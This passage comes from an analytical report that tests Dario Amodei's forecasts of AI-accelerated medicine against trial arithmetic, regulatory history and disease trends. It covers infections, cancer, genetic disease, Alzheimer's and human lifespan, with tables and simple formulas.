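| 0.8 | 630 | 5.5 years | 3,800 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 5 months | 470 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 5 weeks | 110 |

The number of deaths needed falls more than fiftyfold between the first row and the last. Amodei is right that a much better drug can be tested in a much smaller and faster trial.

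He is also broadly right about the drugs. *Treatment Success in Cancer* covers 117 phase 3 trials from 1980 to 2010. In the 77 run by a Canadian public group, the new treatment reduced the odds of a bad outcome by 14% on average. If we treat that as a hazard ratio of 0.86, which is only roughly correct, a trial would need about 1,400 events to detect the effect. These trials averaged about 430 patients, and only a quarter of them had a statistically significant result favouring the new treatment. In the 40 trials run by the drug company GSK, the average reduction was larger, at 39%, and a trial would need about 130 events to detect it.

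Doctors first gave imatinib, a very effective leukaemia drug, to patients in June 1998. Blood counts returned to normal in nearly all the patients with early-stage disease who received a high enough dose. The FDA approved the drug in May 2001, before phase 3 had shown that patients lived longer. Approval took less than three years, which is much faster than today's ten years but still almost three times as long as Amodei's one year.

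### What the formula leaves out

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take one year once AI designed better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who campaigns for faster trials, replied in February 2026 with *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, which argues that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Better drugs fail less often, she argues, but developers still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the endpoint, the outcome that shows whether the treatment works.

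Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, so testing drugs on them is a good way to predict which will work in people. As a result, 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8%. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development, because companies must wait for patients to break bones. Trials usually enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion.

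This shows that a reliable drug can still need a long trial. But Amodei's essay is about large effects, and a drug can be almost certain to work yet have only a small effect. If 2% of patients on existing treatment break a bone each year, a trial of a new drug that prevents a fifth of those fractures needs about 10,000 patients for three and a half years, close to the trials Teslo describes. If the drug prevents 80% of them, the trial needs about 1,000 patients for one year. Osteoporosis trials are long both because fractures are rare and because new drugs add only a modest benefit over existing treatment.

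Teslo's argument is stronger for diseases that take decades to develop. If a drug stops an early change in the brain that leads to dementia ten years later, treated and untreated people will have the same rate of dementia for most of those ten years, so even a perfect drug shows no benefit until the end. Ageing is her most extreme case. She warns that if AI improves drugs but trials stay slow, money will go to diseases for which trials can show results quickly, such as many cancers.

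A reader of her article in Asimov Press replied that nobody would need a 15-year study if every patient with a chronic disease became perfectly healthy within months. That is a fair answer for treatments that reverse an illness doctors can already measure, but not for prevention, where patients look healthy from the start.

Trials also need a minimum number of people to check safety, however well the drug works. If none of 110 treated people has a particular serious side effect, it could still affect almost 3% of patients. To be reasonably sure that it affects fewer than one in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 people with no cases. Before a drug meant for years of use is approved, international guidelines call for about 1,500 people to have taken it, at least 100 of them for a year. Doctors may accept less evidence for a drug that treats a deadly cancer, but they would be wrong to do so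 for a pill that healthy people take to avoid Alzheimer's.

### The circular problem with biomarkers

Researchers can shorten a trial by measuring a biomarker, a sign that stands in for a slower outcome. Regulators accept such substitutes for about 92% of approvals in blood cancers but only about half in solid tumours, according to a 2015 study that Teslo cites. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money, and the study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23%.

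Before anyone can rely on a biomarker, researchers have to show over several trials that drugs which improve it also improve the real outcome, and by a predictable amount. AI could find promising biomarkers, but only in data from people who were followed until the real outcome happened. Transformer describes this as circular, because the trials that would train the AI run at today's speed.

It took 12 years to win acceptance for bone density as a substitute for counting fractures in drug trials. Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow, unclear approval process rather than a lack of scientific ability. Drug companies already hold results from thousands of finished trials. If they shared these results, AI could test many biomarkers without waiting for more, although a biomarker for a new kind of drug would still need new trials. Biomarkers of ageing are harder to test because there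 are few long trials.

### What the COVID vaccines could and could not skip

Amodei's best-known example of a fast approval is the mRNA vaccines, which he says regulators approved in nine months. That is about the time from the first injection in a trial to emergency authorisation, which came 11 months after the virus's genome was published. The first vaccine received full approval in August 2021.

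| Step | What happened in 2020 | Overlapped or shortened? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Moderna settled on a sequence within days of the genome's release in January | Shortened by years of earlier research |
| Animal tests | Continued while the first volunteers received injections from 16 March | Overlapped |
| Trial phases | Phase 3 began on 27 July, while earlier trials were still following their volunteers | Overlapped |
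| Manufacturing | Companies made doses before they knew the vaccines worked | Overlapped |
| Recruitment | Moderna needed almost three months to enrol 30,000 people | Fast, but not skipped |
| Two doses and time to respond | Four weeks (Pfizer) or six (Moderna) before a case counted | No |
| Waiting for infections | First results on 9 and 16 November | No |
| Safety follow-up | The FDA wanted a median of two months after the last dose | No, though it overlapped with the wait for infections |
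| Review | Three weeks for Pfizer, from 20 November to 11 December | Shortened |

Companies that overlapped steps saved time but risked more money. If only 29% of drugs pass phase 2, a company that starts a $100 million phase 3 trial before phase 2 has finished wastes an average of $71 million. With an 80% pass rate, it would waste $20 million. Developers who trust their drugs can afford to overlap more steps, so Teslo separates success and speed too sharply. Researchers can already combine phases 2 and 3. One such design for the nerve disease ALS takes 37 months per drug instead of the typical 6.7 years, according to *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials*.

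The COVID vaccines were about 95% effective. By the formula, four infections would be enough to detect an effect that large. Pfizer counted 170, partly because it had planned for a weaker vaccine and partly because regulators wanted proof of more than a slight benefit. The cases came quickly because infection was so common. Even a very effective vaccine against a rare disease would take much longer to test.

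Amodei thinks the vaccines should arguably have taken about two months, and his essay links this claim to 1Day Sooner, a group that campaigns for trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Such a trial would remove the wait for natural infections. But on Moderna's schedule, six weeks would still pass before the first case could count, leaving little more than two weeks for everything else.

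### Changing the rules for approval

Amodei set out his reforms in June 2026. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, partly because regulators assume that most drugs don't work and many are unsafe. He expects AI to produce so many better candidates that it would "jam or overload" the system. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in six areas:

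- simulating how a drug moves through the body and what it does there;
- predicting toxicity, to avoid tests in several animal species;
- choosing doses, so that trials need to compare fewer of them;
- validating biomarkers with large datasets;
- replacing some comparison patients with data from other sources, known as a synthetic control arm;
- developing substitute endpoints, above all for ageing and brain diseases.

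He also asks for more flexible accelerated approval for drugs that work very well "out of the blue". In the same essay he argues for stricter rules on AI models, including giving the government power to block dangerous ones, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported.

The first three ideas would mostly shorten the animal tests and early trials. A synthetic control arm could almost halve phase 3 recruitment, but patients in old records may differ from those in the trial, and other care may have improved since. Only the substitute endpoints would remove the long wait that Teslo describes, but they are also the riskiest, because a drug can improve a biomarker without helping patients.

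Teslo instead wants more and faster early trials, because small studies in people produce the data that AI lacks. In Australia an ethics committee approves most early trials and the regulator is only notified, while American developers usually have to satisfy both an ethics board and the FDA. According to the industry leaders she interviewed, the Australian system lets trials start about twice as fast. Her plan would speed up learning without lowering the standard of proof for a finished drug, but it would not shorten phase 3.

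Epstein and Niazi propose that regulators choose between the two kinds of evidence by asking what is still uncertain. Laboratory comparisons can resolve almost all the uncertainty about a close copy of an existing biological medicine, and the FDA increasingly accepts that another trial of effectiveness may be unnecessary. Epstein and Niazi insist on a real trial for a first drug against an untested Alzheimer's target.

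Regulators have started to change. The FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on how companies can use AI in their applications. In April 2025 it announced a plan to phase out some animal tests for antibody drugs, and in June a program to cut some reviews from about a year to one or two months. Roland notes that Japan's regulator has appointed a chief AI officer. These changes affect the animal tests, the paperwork and the review, which together take a small part of the 15 years.

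### What drug makers replied in November 2026

Dave Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, responded to the investor video on X the day after its release. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces his post. Ricks wrote that curing the four diseases within a decade would be amazing but was not likely, because most of biology is still unmapped and randomised trials in people limit the pace of everything else. He expected steady, incremental progress. In March, he had said on a podcast that AI was far from curing cancer, according to Fortune (2026).

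His two reasons match the weak points in the evidence so far. The blank map explains why AI-designed drugs do no better than others in phase 2, and proof in humans takes up more than half of the pipeline. Ricks isn't opposed to AI, and Lilly has bought a large Nvidia supercomputer and committed to a $1 billion joint laboratory with Nvidia. But Diogo Rau, Lilly's chief information officer, told Fierce Biotech (*Lilly debuts Nvidia supercomputer with fanfare*) that the idea of discovering new medicines in three months was particularly damaging because people would be disappointed.

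Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, was blunter. According to Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren’t buying It*, he used the phrase "complete BS" when recalling a conversation with an unnamed technology executive who had claimed that AI would cure 90% of human disease in seven years. His reason was that Vertex had asked about 50 AI companies to search its data on 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug. Kalinic mistakenly presents the phrase as a reply to Amodei's timeline.

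That is evidence against the AI companies Vertex hired, not against the powerful AI that Amodei describes. Leiden also did not say how many drugs human chemists would have found in the same data, so there is no comparison. Ricks's point about proof in humans is harder to answer because it applies no matter how capable the AI is.

Other drug makers gave Rawat's source, the Wall Street Journal, similar reasons. Pascal Soriot of AstraZeneca said disease and biology are complicated, and George Yancopoulos of Regeneron expected AI to help in the laboratory but not to perform miracles. Alex Devereson of McKinsey said about a quarter of failures in the middle and late stages come from drugs acting on something other than their target, and that current AI models predict these effects badly.

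At the 2025 average of ten years, a drug that entered human trials in November 2026 would finish them in late 2036, when the decade in Amodei's video ends. At imatinib's speed, a drug could enter trials as late as 2033 and still be ready by then. Meeting Amodei's deadline therefore depends on AI finding many drugs as good as imatinib within about seven years, for diseases where doctors can see the benefit quickly.

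## The forecasts for infections, cancer, genetic disease and Alzheimer's

Medicine is closer to having drugs of that quality for some diseases than for others. In his 2024 essay, Amodei made separate forecasts for infections, cancer, genetic disease and Alzheimer's, each subject to its own conditions.

### Infections

Amodei expects reliable prevention and treatment of "nearly all" natural infectious disease, a category that excludes engineered germs. He reasons that medicine made enormous advances against infection in the twentieth century, so a compressed twenty-first could more or less "finish the job". But he doubts that a disease will disappear everywhere if poverty and inequality persist. He adds in a footnote that fast-evolving germs, such as the resistant strains found in hospitals, could keep medicine from reaching 100%.

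He thinks mRNA vaccines already point towards "vaccines for anything". Such a vaccine carries the instructions for one of a germ's proteins. The patient's cells make the protein, which prepares the immune system to recognise the germ. Designers can target a new germ by changing the instructions, but they still need to know which protein to choose, and the immune response has to be good enough to protect people. Designers have failed to make an effective HIV vaccine for four decades because the virus's surface changes quickly and it can stay hidden inside the DNA of the cells it infects. One large trial in 2009 found modest protection of about 31%, and the large trials since then have found none.

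A drug, rather than a vaccine, may prevent HIV. In a trial that reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women in South Africa and Uganda who received lenacapavir, an injection given twice a year, caught HIV. The FDA approved it for prevention in June 2025. This makes Amodei's forecast easier to meet, since it requires a way to prevent each infection, which doesn't have to be a vaccine.

Drug resistance is harder to eliminate because bacteria keep evolving after each new antibiotic arrives. The World Health Organization reported in October 2025 that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics, and a study in *The Lancet* attributed 1.27 million deaths in 2019 directly to resistance. AI can probably help find new antibiotics, but they are hard to sell because doctors hold them in reserve to keep bacteria from adapting to them. The American company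 Achaogen won approval for an antibiotic in 2018 and went bankrupt less than a year later. More intelligence would not fix this problem unless governments also changed how they pay for antibiotics.

Amodei argues that biomedicine has an unusually good record of putting its inventions to use once they exist. Vaccines are an awkward case for him. The share of people who must be vaccinated to stop a disease from spreading is

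coverage needed = (1 − 1 ÷ R) ÷ E

Here R is the number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune, and E is the vaccine's effectiveness. For measles, R is about 15 and two doses are about 97% effective, so about 96% of people need both doses to stop the disease from spreading. Even a perfect vaccine would require 93% coverage, slightly more than the 92.5% of American kindergarten children who had received both doses in the 2024–25 school year. In 2025 the United States recorded more than 2,000 measles cases, the most in over 30 years.

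Politicians have also cut the research Amodei was counting on. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. That year the government also closed its foreign aid agency and said it would stop funding Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries. Powerful AI might make vaccine design so cheap that such cuts matter less, but the trials and the nurses would still need funding.

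### Cancer: the arithmetic

Amodei calls cancer probably the hardest of these diseases to eliminate completely. His goal of at least 95% fewer deaths and new cases allows for some rare types to persist. As evidence, he cites death rates that have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, which he says puts humanity on track to eliminate most cancer this century even without AI.

That rate is too high for the United States as a whole. Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues (2026) report in *Cancer statistics, 2026* that the American cancer death rate fell 1.5% a year from 2001 to 2023, or 1.8% for men and 1.3% for women. *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* puts the worldwide fall at 23.9% between 1990 and 2023, which works out at about 0.8% a year. All these rates are adjusted for age, so an ageing population does not hide the progress.

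| | Amodei's 2% a year | US rate, 1.5% | World rate, 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall after 50 years | 64% | 53% | 34% |
| Fall after 100 years | 87% | 78% | 56% |
| Years to reach 95% | 148 | 198 | about 360 |

Amodei's weaker claim holds, because a century of decline at either his rate or the American rate would remove most cancer deaths. A 95% reduction would take about 150 years at his rate and about 200 at the American rate, which is longer than the 50 to 100 years of progress he forecasts. To reach 95% in ten years, the death rate would have to fall by 26% every year.

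The trend also reflects more than medical progress. Siegel and colleagues credit less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment for the 34% fall in the American cancer death rate since its peak in 1991, which has averted about 4.8 million deaths. American smoking fell from 42% of adults in 1964 to 11% in 2023, and lung cancer deaths have recently been falling by 4.1% a year. AI that makes laboratories ten times as productive will not speed up the decline in smoking tenfold. If a third of the 1.5% annual decline in the cancer death rate comes from less smoking, medicine accounts for the other 1%, and a century of medical progress at that rate would cut the death rate by 63%.

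Siegel and colleagues estimate that smoking will cause about 183,000 of the 626,000 American cancer deaths expected in 2026. Ending smoking would eventually prevent almost 30% of American cancer deaths without any new discovery.

Outcomes for some cancers are not improving. Deaths from cancer of the body of the womb rose 1.3% a year from 2016 to 2023, and the pancreatic cancer death rate rose slowly from 1996 to 2021. Pancreatic cancer killed 49,451 Americans in 2023, about 8% of all cancer deaths. At that level, pancreatic cancer alone would put Amodei's 95% target out of reach, even if doctors could cure every other type.

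Among people aged 25 to 49, death rates from all cancers combined are falling in all 15 countries studied, but deaths from bowel cancer are rising in some of them, according to *Cancer mortality projections through 2026 among young adults*. In the United Kingdom, bowel cancer deaths at these ages are projected to rise by 27% for men and 21% for women between 2019–2021 and 2026.

### New cases are not falling

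No comparable trend supports Amodei's forecast for incidence, the rate of new diagnoses. Siegel and colleagues found that the American rate for men fell until 2014 and has since stayed at about 500 per 100,000 a year. The rate for women has risen gradually since 1978, reaching 445 in 2022. According to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026), many common cancers, including breast, prostate and pancreatic cancer, are becoming more frequent. Worldwide, the age-adjusted rate fell by an estimated 7% over 33 years, but the uncertainty is wide enough that it may not have fallen at all.

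Incidence is also a poor measure of progress. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* describes death rates as a better measure because changes in detection affect them less than they affect incidence or survival. When American doctors began testing men widely for prostate cancer in the early 1990s, the rate of new cases rose sharply, though the disease had not suddenly become more common. An AI that found every tumour early could likewise raise incidence while saving lives.

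Cutting incidence by 95% means stopping cancer before anyone can diagnose it. About 39% of Americans now develop an invasive cancer at some point, and that would have to fall to about 2%. Amodei says he is most excited about very selective drugs that attack cancer at its earliest stage. Healthy people would have to take these drugs, so they would need the same long trials as other preventive treatments.

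Survival figures are more encouraging. Seventy per cent of Americans diagnosed with cancer between 2015 and 2021 survived at least five years, after adjusting for other causes of death, up from 63% in the mid-1990s. Survival rose from 32% to 62% for myeloma, a blood cancer, and from 2% to 10% for lung cancer that had spread to distant parts of the body. These are real gains for very sick patients, though earlier diagnosis can lengthen measured survival without delaying death.

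### Why one cure won't do

According to Transformer, cancer is a group of more than 200 diseases that affect different cells and organs. Even the cells within one tumour carry different mutations.

This variety lets tumours evolve. A tumour one centimetre across contains about a billion cells. Suppose one cell in ten million carries a mutation that protects it from a drug. If the drug kills all the others, 100 cells remain and the tumour seems to vanish. If those cells double every month, there are a billion again in about two years, and the drug no longer works on any of them.

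Two drugs can do much better. If the mutations that protect against each are independent, only one cell in 100 trillion resists both, and a billion-cell tumour will almost certainly contain none. Combining drugs this way helped doctors cure most childhood leukaemia and control HIV. But a single change, such as making more of a protein that pumps drugs out of the cell, can defeat several drugs at once, and patients can tolerate only so much treatment.

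The same arithmetic supports Amodei's idea of treating cancer very early. A tumour of a million cells, about a millimetre across, would probably contain no cell that resists even the single drug. So evolution is a reason to treat early and combine drugs, but it doesn't show that cancer is incurable. Many clever researchers could also share the work of finding the right combinations for hundreds of diseases.

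They would lack data, though. Cancer has no counterpart to the databank that made AlphaFold possible. Transformer explains that a biopsy captures a few cells at one moment, and that measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so nobody can watch the same cells become resistant. Tumours also send signals through the blood that prepare other organs for the cancer's spread, and researchers cannot see this process in a dish.

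Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, made a broader objection on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast. She said there are already more scientists than laboratories can equip, and that medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days by some estimates while the number of new treatments approved has stayed flat. The 73-day figure probably measures how much people publish, which is a poor measure of how much they understand. Her point about laboratories is stronger and agrees with Amodei's account of limiting factors.

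### What the newest vaccine trial found

Amodei also expects AI to make it cheap to tailor treatment to the genome of each patient's cancer. Moderna and Merck have now tested a treatment of this kind in a large trial. Their vaccine, intismeran autogene, carries mRNA instructions for copies of mutations found in the patient's tumour, so that immune cells learn to attack cells that have them. Patients also receive Merck's drug Keytruda, which removes a brake that cancer cells use to hold back the immune system.

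The phase 3 trial enrolled 1,137 people whose melanoma, a skin cancer, had been surgically removed but was likely to return. Two patients received the vaccine and Keytruda for every one who received Keytruda alone. According to RTTNews' *Merck, Moderna Personalized MRNA Caner Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk* (2026), 82.2% of those given both were alive and free of cancer after two years, compared with 70.0% of those given Keytruda alone. Adding the vaccine cut the risk of recurrence or death by 42%.

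Within two years, the vaccine prevented a recurrence or death in about 12 of every 100 patients, while about 18 relapsed or died anyway. That is an excellent result for a cancer drug, but far from a 95% reduction. The benefit may well last. OncLive (2026) reports that in the earlier phase 2 trial the reduction was 49% after five years, though the trial was so small that the true figure could be anywhere from 11% to 71%. Nobody yet knows how much the vaccine lengthens life, and the companies are still collecting those data, according to BioSpace's *Moderna stock nearly doubles as Merck-partnered mRNA cancer vaccine meets Phase 3*.

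Personal vaccines may also work better against melanoma than against other cancers, because melanoma cells usually carry many mutations, which give the immune system more targets. In KSL's *Merck/Moderna cancer vaccine cuts melanoma death or recurrence risk by 42%*, an analyst at the bank RBC says melanoma "was supposed to be the best case". Moderna's shares fell by more than 17% on the day the figures came out. The companies are testing the combination in lung, kidney and bladder cancer, and those results will be a better guide to how widely personal vaccines can work.

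Some people in Silicon Valley presented the vaccine as an AI discovery. Transformer calls that a huge stretch, because the companies used ordinary machine learning and had begun testing the vaccine in patients before ChatGPT existed. Moderna hopes to start selling it in 2027.

### Genetic disease

Amodei thinks much better embryo screening will "likely" make it possible to prevent most genetic disease, and that a safer and more reliable descendant of CRISPR "may" cure most of it in people already born. He expects diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells to take the longest to cure. He doesn't support these forecasts with a trend, although he does for cancer.

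Embryo screening already works for diseases caused by a known fault in a single gene. Doctors create embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test a few cells from each, and transfer one without the disease. If a disease requires two faulty copies of a gene and each parent carries one, each embryo has a one in four chance of being affected. With five embryos, the chance that all are affected is about one in a thousand.

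Fewer than 3% of American babies are born through IVF, and many couples learn that they carry a faulty gene only when they have a sick child. Other faults arise for the first time in the egg, the sperm or the embryo, so testing the parents would miss them. Preventing most genetic disease would therefore mean offering genetic tests to nearly everyone who wants children, and IVF to many who could conceive without it. Many would refuse, and some would object to choosing between embryos at all. Better technology could make the process cheaper and less unpleasant, but parents would still have to decide whether to use it.

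For people already born, the most encouraging case is KJ Muldoon, a baby in Philadelphia with a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. His doctors, Kiran Musunuru and Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas, led a team that designed a treatment for his particular mutation in about six months. The treatment used base editing, a relative of CRISPR that changes one letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. He received the first dose in February 2025, and afterwards he could eat more protein and take less medicine. His doctors described this as a benefit, not a cure. They did not biopsy his liver because of the risk, so they don't know how many cells they corrected.

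The speed of this case supports Amodei, because design, manufacture and safety testing took months. Thousands of other mutations would each need their own editor, though, which AI could help to design and check. Regulators would also have to accept evidence from one editor in support of the next, since nobody can run a normal trial for a mutation that only one child has.

Getting the editor into the right cells is the main obstacle. Muldoon's treatment travelled through the blood in fatty particles, which naturally collect in the liver. Blood diseases are also within reach, because doctors can take out the patient's stem cells, edit them and put them back. The FDA approved the first CRISPR treatment of this kind, for sickle cell disease, in December 2023. However, patients first need harsh chemotherapy to make room for the edited cells.

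Muscles and the brain are much harder to reach. Researchers often use harmless viruses as carriers, but these have little room for an editor, and the immune system usually blocks a second dose. Reaching all the muscles takes a very large first dose. In 2025 two teenagers died of liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, a gene therapy of this type for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Amodei is right to hedge about whole-body diseases. A good carrier for each tissue would be the kind of discovery he expects AI to make often, since one carrier could be used for many diseases.

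### Alzheimer's

Amodei forecasts that Alzheimer's will be prevented rather than cured, and he thinks prevention may be fairly simple once scientists understand the cause. He admits the cause has been very hard to find and that the protein beta-amyloid is involved in some complicated way. He is "bullish" because he thinks better measuring tools could isolate what each part of the disease does. There is no trend to extrapolate, so he relies on his judgment about what sort of problem Alzheimer's is.

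The newest drugs remove amyloid, which forms clumps called plaques in patients' brains. Lecanemab's main trial followed 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, those on placebo got worse by 1.66 points and those on the drug by 1.21. The drug slowed decline by 27%, equivalent to a delay of about five months. About one patient in eight on the drug had swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms. Donanemab, a similar drug, cleared the plaques of about three quarters of patients within 18 months, but slowed their decline by only about a third at best.

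These drugs clear amyloid as intended, but the disease continues. One explanation is that amyloid starts the damage years before any symptoms, and a second protein, tau, or inflammation then carries it on. Genetic evidence supports this. Some families inherit mutations that increase harmful amyloid and develop Alzheimer's young, while a rare variant found in Iceland reduces amyloid and protects against the disease. The other explanation is that amyloid is only one of many contributors to ordinary old-age Alzheimer's, which fits the fact that many old people have plaques but no dementia.

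Better measurement has already helped. Scans now show both amyloid and tau in living brains, and they have revealed that plaques appear a decade or more before symptoms. In May 2025 the FDA cleared the first blood test to help diagnose Alzheimer's. But the early appearance of plaques does not prove that they cause the disease. To find out, researchers have to remove amyloid from people who have no symptoms and see whether they stay well. Such trials began in 2020 and follow people for about four years, and one that tested several combinations of causes would take longer. Better measurement can help scientists choose which trial to run and may eventually shorten trials, but it is unlikely to replace them.

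Amodei has better support for his claim that the answer might be simple. In 2025 a team led by Pascal Geldsetzer of Stanford University published a study in *Nature* of a Welsh vaccination programme against shingles, a painful rash caused by the chickenpox virus. People born just after 2 September 1933 qualified for the vaccine, while those born just before never did. Vaccination cut new dementia diagnoses by about a fifth over seven years. The vaccine is the most likely reason for the drop, because the two groups differed in age by only a few weeks. The researchers needed a good idea and medical records, but no new instrument. An AI could search existing records for many more cases where a policy happened to divide similar people in this way, though it would still have to find out why the vaccine works.

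### Heart disease, diabetes and obesity

Amodei groups heart disease, obesity and diabetes with other ailments that mostly seem "easier" than cancer and Alzheimer's, and forecasts better treatments for them. As he says, deaths from heart disease have already fallen by more than half, and drugs such as semaglutide, which copy a gut hormone called GLP-1, have helped many people lose weight and lower their blood sugar. In a trial of more than 17,000 overweight people with heart disease, semaglutide also cut heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease by 20%. Yet heart disease still killed 680,981 Americans in 2023, more than any other cause, according to Siegel and colleagues. Many of them could have benefited from cheap blood pressure pills and statins, and many people who start GLP-1 drugs stop within a year because of cost or side effects. Treatments that are easier to take, such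 as injections that last for months, might help as much as drugs with new targets. But semaglutide did not slow Alzheimer's in two large trials reported in November 2025.

### Which forecasts need new ideas most

The table ranks the forecasts by judgment, from the one that most needs new ideas to the one that most depends on getting existing treatments to people.

| Forecast | New ideas still needed | Work needed to reach people |
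|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's prevention | The cause, or at least a treatment that works before symptoms | Testing healthy people and treating them for years |
| Cancer, 95% fewer deaths and cases | Combinations and early treatments for many separate diseases | Screening, giving up smoking, access to care |
| Genetic disease, cure | Carriers for the brain, muscles and other tissues | Making one-off treatments affordable |
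| Heart disease, diabetes and obesity, better treatment | Longer-lasting, better-tolerated drugs | Keeping people on treatment for decades |
| Genetic disease, prevention | Few, for single-gene diseases | Testing parents and offering IVF |
| Infections | Vaccines for the hardest germs, and a supply of new antibiotics | Persuading people, paying for doses and reaching them |

Amodei ranks cancer as the hardest of these diseases. Alzheimer's ranks above it in this report because doctors can already cure some cancers, so researchers know what success looks like, while nobody has stopped Alzheimer's in a single patient. But cancer may still take longer to solve completely, since it is hundreds of problems and Alzheimer's may turn out to be one or a few.

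More intelligence should help most with the forecasts near the top of the table, which are also the ones where patients must wait longest to learn whether a treatment worked. Near the bottom, AI could still help by making vaccines easier to deliver, either by removing the need for refrigeration or by reducing several doses to one. It can help less where a good vaccine already exists but parents decline it.

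## The forecast of a doubled human lifespan

Amodei's last and most radical medical forecast is a human lifespan of 150 years. Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, so he calls it "on trend" for a compressed twenty-first century to double it again. He accepts that slowing ageing differs from saving children from infections, but says in a footnote that this is one place where he is willing to trust the trend despite the biology, because every smooth trend in a complex phenomenon combines many different parts.

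At Davos in January 2025, Amodei made the forecast more conditional. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he said that if doubling the average lifespan would otherwise take 100 years, AI might do it in five to ten.

He also writes that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50% with few ill effects, and that some turtles live for 200 years, so humans can't be at a theoretical limit. He thinks that once people live to 150, medicine might reach "escape velocity" and let most people alive today live as long as they want, though he says there is no guarantee that this is biologically possible.

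### The trend points to 110

Amodei's figures are roughly right. Life expectancy in the United States rose from 49 years in 1900 to 78 in 2007, according to *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011*. *A study of trends and projection of life expectancy* reports that worldwide life expectancy rose from 51 years in 1960 to 73 in 2023.

But going from 40 to 75 adds 35 years, and adding 35 more gives 110. To reach 150, the next century of progress would have to add 75 years, more than twice as many as the last. Amodei extends the percentage increase, while demographers usually describe the trend in years. In the best-known example, Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found in 2002 that women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest had risen by three months a year for 160 years, or 25 years a century.

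Life expectancy could rise so fast because it is an average. It estimates how long a baby born this year would live if today's death rates never changed. If a third of babies die in infancy and the rest live to 60 on average, life expectancy is 40. If all those babies were saved, it would jump to 60, even though adults would live no longer than before.

Much of the twentieth-century gain in life expectancy came from fewer deaths at young ages. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) studied lifespans by year of birth in 23 rich countries. In Switzerland, life expectancy rose on average by half a year with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. Almost half of that gain came from fewer deaths before the age of five, and only about a fifth from fewer deaths after 60.

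Rich countries now have few child deaths left to prevent. Andrade and colleagues used six methods to forecast how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live, and every method showed the gains slowing, by 37 to 52% in the longest-lived countries. At the old pace, people born in 1980 would have lived to 100 on average, but no generation born by 2000 is forecast to reach that average. Some of the methods underestimated lifespans when the researchers tested them on people born between 1919 and 1938, but those errors were too small to explain the whole slowdown. Even if death rates fall twice as fast as forecast, average lifespan in Switzerland would rise by about a third of a year with each successive birth year, down from half a year.

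There is some support for Amodei's footnote. When rich countries had few infections left to prevent, better treatment of heart disease and other illnesses of later life kept life expectancy rising for decades. The newest European evidence is also more encouraging than the averages. In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) studied 450 regions of western Europe. Between the early 1990s and 2019, the average yearly gain in life expectancy fell from about 100 days to 55 for men and from 72 to 35 for women. In the longest-lived regions, though, it held fairly steady at around two and a half months for men and one and a half for women. The slowdown elsewhere was associated with deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, and results in other regions show that such deaths can be avoided.

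So there is no sign of a limit yet. But a century of gains at the pace of those leading regions would add about 21 years for men and 12 or 13 for women.

### Nine halvings

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that the risk of death rises exponentially with age. In rich countries today it doubles about every eight years from roughly age 30. Someone with a 1% chance of dying at 62 will have about a 2% chance at 70, 4% at 78 and 8% at 86.

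It follows that halving the death rate at every age buys only eight years, because everyone then faces the risk that people eight years younger face now. In general:

years added = 8 × log₂(old death rate ÷ new death rate)

If each halving of death rates adds about eight years to the average lifespan, raising it from 80 to 150 would take almost nine halvings. Death rates would have to fall about 430-fold at every age. An 80-year-old would then be about as likely to die within a year as a ten-year-old is now.

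| Fall in death rates at every age | Years added | Life expectancy, starting from 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 | 83 |
| 50% | 8 | 88 |
| 90% | 27 | 107 |
| 99% | 53 | 133 |
| 99.8% | 70 | 150 |

The first row approximates a complete cure for cancer, which causes about a fifth of American deaths. The US National Center for Health Statistics has estimated the gain at roughly three years, slightly more than the formula gives because cancer causes a larger share of deaths in middle age. The gain is small because most people who die of cancer are old, and a 78-year-old saved from it still has a 78-year-old's heart, arteries and brain.

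Curing diseases one at a time therefore can't produce the lifespan Amodei forecasts, unless medicine cures nearly all of them and the ones that would appear next. Slowing ageing could produce it. If a 30-year-old with 50 years left aged at two-fifths of the normal speed, those 50 years would become about 120 and she would live to 150. A 55-year-old with 25 years left would have to age at about a quarter of the normal speed, or have some of the damage repaired. These are very large changes to human biology, but each is a single target.

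### Olshansky's case and the reply to it

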